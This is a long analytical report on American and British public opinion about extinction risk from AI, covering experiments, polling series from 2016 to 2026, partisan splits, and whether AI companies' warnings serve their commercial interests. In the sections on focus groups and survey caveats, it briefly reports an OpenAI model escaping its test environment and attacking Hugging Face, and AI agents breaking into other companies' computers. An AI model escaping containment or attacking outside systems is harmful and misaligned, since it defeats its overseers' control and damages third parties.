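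Party differences support the same conclusion. Roniger notes that Republicans already perceived more risk from AI than other Americans but gave less support to regulating it. Their lower support may reflect a lack of trust in government rather than doubt about the danger.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans for their opinion and their reasons. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

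| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection to the CAIS statement was that other problems are more important. The statement's wording encourages this objection because it puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents said AI did not belong with those two dangers, though someone who thinks so might still want laws against dangerous AI. Others thought climate change, which the statement omits, was more important. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of the younger half put other problems first, compared with 28% of the older half.

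The comparison probably gave the statement some of its force, since it showed readers at once how serious the signatories thought the danger was, but it also gave them something to reject. A randomised experiment could measure how much agreement the comparison loses by giving half of the participants the full sentence and the other half a version that ends after "global priority". Adding climate change to the list might win back some younger people but lose people who distrust warnings about the climate. Rethink Priorities did not test alternative wordings.

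Only about 3% of those who disagreed, or roughly 1% of the whole sample, dismissed campaigners as science fiction enthusiasts, a reaction that campaigners often worry about. Far more thought the danger was not urgent. Some said it need not be a priority now because present AI could not destroy humanity, but they did not explain why it would be safe to wait.

The reasons people give for their opinions are not always the real ones. Someone who dislikes technology executives, for example, may write about climate change because it sounds like a better argument. The sample was not weighted to represent the country, and people answered before the incidents of 2026. "Not yet" may be harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

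### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In all of these experiments, the researchers varied what people read. To measure the influence of developers, they would also need to vary who appeared to be speaking while keeping the words the same. Very few researchers have done this for warnings about AI, and none of the experiments above compares a company head, an employee, an academic and a politician as speakers.

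Zhang (2026) came closest to testing whether the source of a warning about existential risk changes its effect. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock Weibo post describing a risk from AI. Zhang randomly attributed the post to AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated the post's credibility and their own fear of AI and trust in it. Zhang published the data and method in June, but no results. The posts contrasted visible with invisible risks and did not specifically address existential risk. Any results might not apply in countries where people have a different relationship with their government and technology companies.

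Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts also included randomly assigned readings. Some respondents read Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Others read the software engineer Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or an ordinary magazine article about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* presents this as a way to compare reactions to different arguments. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the speaker, because every author made a different case. The survey had only about 110 respondents, so each reading would also have had few readers.

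The focus groups run by Engagious offer the most direct evidence on how audiences respond to warnings from company heads. In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive because a real event made the future danger plausible.

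This does not prove that incidents persuade people better than executives do. Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it made other changes between the rounds, such as replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. The second script also gave details, while the first relied on authority. If Amodei had described the Hugging Face attack himself, conservatives might have listened to him.

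Polls on trust are a poor substitute for an experiment, because people who say they trust professors may still pay more attention to a chief executive who admits that his own product is dangerous. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists were among the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the trusted sources include its preferred speakers. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study in which Americans and Dutch people trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

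People might trust a company head's warning because of the person's expertise, or suspect that it is advertising. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving five groups the same paragraph, signed by a company head, an employee, a professor, a politician or no one. To detect a difference between 50% and 57% agreement with reasonable reliability, they would need about 800 people in each group, or 4,000 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment alone. Another version could mention that the employee had given up shares, as Coxon did.

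Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of a warning's effect comes from the developer giving it and how much from the argument itself. If the company head's version changed opinions no more than the unsigned one, developers would matter mainly because they get the warning into the news. If it changed them much more, a few executives would have unusual power over what the public fears, and their reasons for speaking would matter more.

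## Opinion polls from 2016 to 2026

The experiments recorded what people thought minutes after reading a warning. Opinion polls can show how common a fear is across a whole country and, if the pollster keeps asking the same question over the years, whether it is growing. Our World in Data, a research site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most AI surveys capture a single moment and that comparable data over time are rare.

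### The longest series on extinction

Since April 2023 the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race". The table adds together those who answered "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Date of poll | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
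| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The low point of 36% comes from a survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, a marketing news site. YouGov (2025) published the two figures for 2025, and YouGov (2026) published the spring 2026 figure. In the spring poll, 18% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not sure. The September figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares political groups' responses with those from 2023.

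YouGov tested the question in 2023 by asking it in two polls. In the first, the question on extinction followed a question about the proposed pause in AI training and a mention of fears of profound risks, which might have made people more worried. In the second, YouGov dropped that introduction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% did, and the share who were concerned hardly changed. The 2026 version has no "impossible" option, so even this series is not perfectly uniform, but the 2023 test suggests that such details matter little.

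Between spring 2023 and spring 2026, AI improved enormously and many well-known people warned of extinction. Yet the share of Americans who were concerned fell by about ten points and then returned almost to its starting level. The warnings of 2023 therefore did not cause a lasting rise after April of that year. They may have caused one before then, but YouGov's first poll came after the March pause letter, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

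Pew Research Center (2026) has polled Americans for longer on a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date of poll | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

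Almost all of the rise in general unease about AI happened within eight months. In that time ChatGPT became famous, Hinton left Google, and the pause letter and the CAIS statement appeared, so the warnings are only one possible cause. Unlike concern about extinction, this unease did not fade in 2024.

### How big does a change have to be?

A poll of 1,000 people will differ a little from the country as a whole because of who happens to be in it. A comparison of two polls contains this error twice. For two random samples of equal size, the smallest change that would count as significant at the usual 5% threshold is

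smallest change = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people in each poll. With p at 0.45 and n at 1,000, the answer is 0.044, or about 4.4 percentage points. If one such poll finds 45% and the next finds 48%, opinion may not have changed at all.

The threshold is higher for YouGov's polls. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers and gives some answers more weight than others, so that the sample matches the population in age, education, past votes and other characteristics. Weighting makes the results less precise. YouGov states a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 1,099 people in its spring 2026 poll, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample of that size. The same adjustment raises the threshold from 4.4 points to about 5.6.

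By that standard, the fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both real changes. The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 barely meets it. The differences between April and November 2023, and between June 2025 and spring 2026, are too small to interpret. A national figure for September 2026 would need to be about 51% or higher to establish a rise since the spring.

These calculations account only for chance, not for the possibility that people who volunteer for online panels think differently about technology from people who don't.

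### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The most detailed results are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reports that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

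Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents. Coxon and the company heads had spent the month talking mainly about systems that escape human control, but many people who agreed that AI could threaten humanity may have been thinking of human misuse.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". Harming people could mean something far less severe than ending humanity, such as an AI system giving one patient the wrong drug. Respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

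Other outlets described the 63% figure from a Politico poll in different ways. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* says that Politico had asked about the odds of AI causing human extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes the result as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, gives the most cautious description of the three, reporting that about two thirds saw a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk of something without fearing it, or fear something very unlikely.

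### How the wording makes the number

| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
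| AI is one of the three most likely causes of human extinction | YouGov (2025), August 2025 | 16% |

The first and last rows both come from real polls of Americans, so a campaigner could cite the first and a sceptic the last. The difference in dates explains little of the gap between the two results.

Asking whether people are "concerned about the possibility" of an event mixes two judgements, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Parents may be very concerned that their child will be kidnapped even though they know it almost never happens. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer "very concerned".

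Quinnipiac's figure is 28 points above YouGov's, although both questions use the word "concerned". Quinnipiac asked about AI that could potentially threaten survival, which is easier to accept than YouGov's wording, that AI will end the human race. In addition, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the people who were unsure raises YouGov's concerned share from 45% to about 54%. The remaining 19-point gap could come from the wording, events between April and September, or differences in how the two pollsters find and question people.

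Questions that use the word "likely" measure only perceived probability, but their results still vary widely between polls. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. When The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only about a quarter called extinction from AI likely. The share of Americans who expect such an outcome is very unlikely to have halved in eight months, especially while YouGov's own series was level or rising. More probably, the pollsters asked about different events in different contexts.

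The Yahoo poll gives another reason for caution about such questions. In it, 61% said AI would likely keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half of respondents thought AI would destroy humanity, more than a tenth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people could destroy themselves with AI less intelligent than they are. But some respondents probably found each statement plausible as they read it, without comparing it with the others.

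YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain on 10 September 2026 whether human extinction from AI was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". "Realistic" does not correspond to a specific probability. One person might use it for anything physically possible and another only for something more likely than not, so the answers cannot be converted into a chance of extinction.

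A question about the "most likely cause" of human extinction measures how respondents rank the risks, but not how probable they consider each one. A respondent who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive can still choose AI, and one who sees a 20% chance of extinction from AI can leave it out if they consider nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely causes.

Answers to questions about remedies depend just as much on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in autumn 2025 that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A year later, Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. The difference probably reflects the options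 more than a fall in support for a halt, since the year between the polls was one of incidents and warnings. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only restriction mentioned seem to prefer a slowdown when it is offered.

### Agreement is not priority

None of these percentages measures how much the issue matters to people relative to other issues. The Argument's poll allows the most direct comparison, because the same voters answered questions about extinction and about their priorities. About a quarter called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI, for any reason, among their two most important issues. Even if all of that 6% thought extinction likely, at least three quarters of the people who thought so ranked other issues higher.

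Rankings of dangers give a similar impression. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth by the share of people who were at least somewhat concerned. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three causes from a longer list.

| Possible cause of extinction | Among the three most likely |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
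| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| A volcano, tsunami or similar event | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |

Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. In the spring 2026 YouGov poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio), 54% about privacy, 45% about job replacement and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. Even for the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest of the 15 listed dangers, 37% were very concerned, twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

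Polls that list dangers remind people of some they might not have thought of. Open questions avoid this by letting people answer in their own words. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the CAIS statement, the most common type of answer was that other problems mattered more. This fits the rankings, but these people had already disagreed with the statement, so they were not typical of the public.

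Extinction risks other than AI also get low priority. In a separate YouGov survey, a quarter of Americans thought climate change would probably cause human extinction, but more than twice as many expected it to flood cities or damage the global economy. People seem more ready to believe in severe damage than in human extinction, whatever the cause.

Priorities can also change suddenly. In a discussion of The Argument's results, one of the magazine's analysts compared AI with abortion in the United States. Polls showed that overturning the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court had overturned the right. Another speaker feared that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters. That forecast is reasonable, but the break-ins of July 2026 were a small crisis of this kind, and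 many people in later focus groups had never heard of them.

### A new political divide

In 2023, concern about extinction from AI differed little between liberals and conservatives. YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be due to chance. If each poll included 300 liberals, a change of about ten points would be statistically significant, even after allowing for weighting. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from chance.

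Other questions produce a similar split between the parties. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The partisan divide was already forming before September. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the possibility that any technology, not just AI, would end the human race. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, general confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

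One result from 2025 seems to contradict this. From YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction, 18% of Republicans but only 12% of Democrats chose AI. However, people could choose only three causes, and 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Democrats also chose pandemics more often. This left them fewer choices for AI, so they may have been just as worried about it.

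Elite cues are a plausible explanation for the divide. President Trump's dismissal of fears about AI may have reassured his supporters and made his opponents more suspicious. Their confidence in AI began to diverge after he won the election in late 2024, which fits this explanation. But polls taken at different times cannot show whether people followed Trump or reacted to something else, such as AI companies' closeness to his administration or the effect of AI on their own work.

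Conservatives' steady level of concern also has two possible explanations. The incidents and warnings of 2026 may not have affected it, or the news may have raised it while signals from their own party lowered it by about as much. An experiment that randomly showed conservatives the news with or without the president's comments could distinguish between the two.

The divide is narrower on what governments should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view.

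### Trust in the people who give the warning

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all.

Trust in AI companies was already low in May, when 78% of the 2,064 adults surveyed by CBS News (2026) thought the companies promoted AI to give themselves more power. However, people do not want to exclude the companies from every decision. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how the most advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists.

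In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. Their concern about AI does not depend on confidence in the executives who warn about it. It may come from other speakers, from the incidents of the summer, or from the distrust itself, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when it is controlled by people one doesn't trust.

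Pollsters who ask only about "trust" combine people who think AI executives exaggerate the danger with people who think the executives hide it. These two groups would react to the same warning in opposite ways.

### Britain and other countries

In 2016, the first year of YouGov's British series on the causes of extinction, 5% of people included robots or AI among the most likely causes. The figure in the American poll of August 2025 was 16%, but the two results don't show a trend because they come from different countries.

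More recent British surveys have asked about AI in general. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Fear of AI can mean fear of unemployment or surveillance, so the 41% figure does not measure belief in existential risk.

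After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was growing in Britain too. By late October, though, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that worries centred on privacy and trust, everyday concerns that also come first in American polls. It also reported that half of Britons used AI every week.

Few comparable figures on extinction exist outside the United States, but Pew has asked people in 25 countries whether they are more concerned or excited about AI. In 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Americans were among the most worried of those surveyed, so American polls may not reflect opinion in other countries.

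### Did the September warnings change opinion?

The best test would be two polls with the same question and method, one taken just before 8 September and one just after, but the closest available comparisons are weaker.

| Measure | Before September | September or later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 34%, March 2026 | 34%, September 2026 |
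| AI is developing too fast (different pollsters) | 71%, May 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |
| Liberals concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

Only Quinnipiac repeated a question within six months, and its results did not change. The March figures come from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). But the question is about people's own day-to-day lives, and someone could become much more afraid for humanity while still finding AI useful at work. The result is therefore evidence against a general shift in opinion against AI in September, but not against a rise in fear of extinction.

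Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October. The May poll shows that a large majority already thought AI was moving too fast four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The lower October figure doesn't show that support for a slowdown fell after his call, because the pollsters use different methods.

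The YouGov figures show the largest change, but it took place over more than three years. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in March 2026 suggests that part of the change came before September. It is also unclear how many of the September interviews took place before Coxon's thread.

Much of the recent worsening of opinion about AI also came earlier. According to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Concern about extinction also fell and then recovered in YouGov's polls. Some people's answers about the end of humanity may partly reflect how they feel about AI in general.

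Several other developments could have raised concern in 2026:

- **Jobs.** The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for the later figure.
- **Privacy.** In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026) in April, 63% of voters said AI mostly hurt privacy and 13% said it helped.
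- **Incidents.** The July break-ins gave people a reason to worry before Coxon or Amodei spoke.
- **Local disputes.** Opposition to data centers had been growing since early 2026.
- **Party politics.** Democrats may have become more suspicious of AI as the president embraced it.

These causes also overlap with the warnings. Amodei cited the July break-ins in his essay, so a reader who became worried was reacting to both the break-ins and his warning.

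The warnings probably raised fear of extinction somewhat in September. YouGov reported growing concern in both the United States and Britain that month, and experiments have shown that reading about catastrophic risks can increase concern immediately. The size of the rise is unknown. Even before the warnings, Americans were uneasy about AI, wanted more regulation of it and had little trust in the companies.

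The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its February–March survey. By interviewing the same people again, it could see which of them had changed their minds since the summer, instead of comparing two different samples. It could also ask whether they had heard of Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay. But people who follow such news may differ from those who don't, so the results would be better evidence of which people changed their minds than of why they did.

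## Do the companies' warnings serve their business?

Polls show that most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies, but not what Americans think those executives gain by calling their own products dangerous. Critics have suggested that a warning can benefit a company by making its product look powerful, by leading to rules that keep competitors out, or by keeping legislators busy with the future while products already on sale stay unregulated. Any one of these claims could be true of a company without the others being true.

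### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI's dangers work as advertising. He says companies with enormous valuations have to convince investors that their product is very powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the speakers may not intend to advertise.

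Decisions to hold back a model are open to the same suspicion. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. The decision made news around the world, and the company released the full model nine months later. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, only to a limited group of people who defend computer systems. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it also publicized how good the model was at finding flaws.

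Serazio gives no sales or investment figures. His own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI fits the argument poorly, because he found themes of efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If danger sold subscriptions, some company would probably have put it in a commercial. Danger might still impress investors, but that is hard to test because a powerful new model can both prompt a warning and raise the company's value.

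### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture can work through fixed costs. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 100% for one that takes in $10 million. The larger company pays for the audit but may gain overall if the rule drives smaller rivals out.

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. Baptists wanted American states to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed competition from legal sellers. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI and compared company heads who ask for regulation to the bootleggers.

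Anthropic (2026) answered the charge in February, when it announced a donation to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It wrote that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to companies that make the most powerful models. That limit would exempt small start-ups, but not rivals just behind the leaders. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. It gives national security as the reason, but would benefit commercially even if that reason is sincere.

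### Talk of the future, delay in the present

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, which from 1953 postponed regulation by saying that more research was needed. He argues that AI companies delay regulation too, but by the opposite method, drawing attention to a future danger so large that discrimination and deepfakes look minor beside it. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making.

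Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 listed risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the CAIS statement in a speech, and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months afterwards. He doesn't think the executives needed a secret plan, since they could have noticed that the message worked.

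The sequence is weak evidence that one event caused the next. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 included both its rules on present harms and extra duties for the most capable models. The Commission made its main proposal to delay parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. By then, politicians were talking more about competitiveness than about extinction. Kayser-Bril also considers it significant that executives called for a halt in a March 2023 letter and then ignored it, but Musk was the only head of a leading developer who signed the letter.

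### The replies

Defenders of the companies point out that many of the founders feared AI before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Musk, Altman and Amodei also warned in public before they founded OpenAI or Anthropic. These early warnings rule out the idea that company heads invented the fear to promote existing products, but they do not explain why the warnings continue. The fear also helped the founders attract staff and donors.

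Jacob Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned, says that executives are more worried in private than in the press. If he is right, they understate their fear in public, which they would be unlikely to do if their warnings were meant as advertising.

Warnings can also harm the companies. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, said the industry had underestimated public anger at systems that may take people's jobs and "maybe kill us all". This argument is partly right, but it overstates how much of the hostility comes from the warnings. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

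### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Private speech | Rules that bind the speaker | Spending | When a warning is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | As worried as in public, or more | Supports them, even if they cost the speaker more than rivals | Backs candidates who want strict rules | Keeps warning and gives up time or sales |
| Advertising | Treats the danger as a selling point | Opposes any that limit sales | Promotes the product's power | Stops once customers or investors are put off |
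| Capture | Discusses how rules would affect rivals | Supports those that hurt rivals more | Backs candidates who want those particular rules | Keeps warning while the rules still pay |
| Delay | Discusses how to avoid rules on present products | Prefers voluntary or distant ones | Opposes legislators who regulate present products | Changes the subject once legislators act on the warning |

Sincere fear and attempted regulatory capture are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that a company will support a rule that reduces danger and also hurts its competitors. A better test is whether the company supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. Opposition to one bill is weaker evidence of insincerity, because someone who fears AI can still think a law is badly written.

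### Private messages

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private messages public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement". The two men had no product to advertise and no reason to pretend to each other, yet the May message expresses both fear of AI and rivalry with Google.

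In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". So OpenAI's leaders privately valued at least one public principle partly for its usefulness, though that principle was openness, not the danger of AI.

Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, is an example of mixed motives. In September 2017 he and Sutskever told Musk they feared any one person gaining absolute control of advanced AI. In private notes from the same year, which became public in January 2026, Brockman asked himself what would make him a billionaire.

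Lawyers for two hostile parties selected these messages to help their own cases. Most predate ChatGPT and concern one company, so they are poor evidence of why anyone issued a warning in 2023 or 2026.

### What the companies lobbied for

Companies take sides on bills in letters to legislators, which allow a closer comparison with their public warnings.

| Company | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 |
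|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the 2025 code of practice | Opposed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count | Welcomed the final version |
| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed before it passed | Called an early version too broad; welcomed the final one |
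| Google | Lobbied to put more of the duties on companies that use the models; signed the code with reservations | Opposed | No public endorsement | No public endorsement |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed | No endorsement before it passed | No public endorsement |

OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its warnings. *Time* reported in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, that the company had quietly lobbied European officials for lighter rules. When California considered SB 1047, which would have made developers legally responsible for safety precautions on their largest models, OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. A person who fears AI could sincerely hold that view, but no federal law on the subject was close to passing, so defeating the bill meant having no binding rule.

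More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour of SB 1047, some against their employer's position. Musk also supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. His support is evidence that he was sincere, but a slower race would also have helped xAI, which was trying to catch up.

Google's opposition is weaker evidence about Demis Hassabis, who signed the CAIS statement, because he runs one part of a much larger company and does not direct its lobbying on his own. Meta's position was consistent with what its leaders had said, since they had never called AI an extinction risk.

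Among the developers, Anthropic has acted most like a company that sincerely fears AI, but its early support for regulation involved little sacrifice. It backed SB 1047 only after legislators had accepted several of its changes, including the removal of a proposed new state agency. SB 53, which it also backed, required developers to publish safety plans of a kind that Anthropic already published.

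By July 2026, Anthropic was arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and ultimately be able to slow or block dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). Such a law could stop Anthropic's own products, so the proposal is better evidence than its endorsement of SB 53 that the company's warnings don't just serve its business. But the proposal places no limits on the company until a legislature acts, and a company head can later oppose what he proposed, as Altman did with licensing.

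Federal lobbying disclosures add little evidence about the companies' motives, because companies must name the subjects they lobby on but not which clauses they want removed. OpenAI's reported spending on lobbyists rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

### Election money

Most AI money in the 2026 congressional elections went through super PACs, where two networks dominated. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

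| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in place unless Congress passes stronger ones |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Funds | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left after the elections | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |
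| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Most of these figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First's fundraising total comes from Axios (2026), *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, so his primary in June was close to a direct vote on an AI safety law. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. The $21.3 million is slightly below the sum of Stan's figures. Voters learned less about AI than the amount spent might suggest, because Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.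 Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

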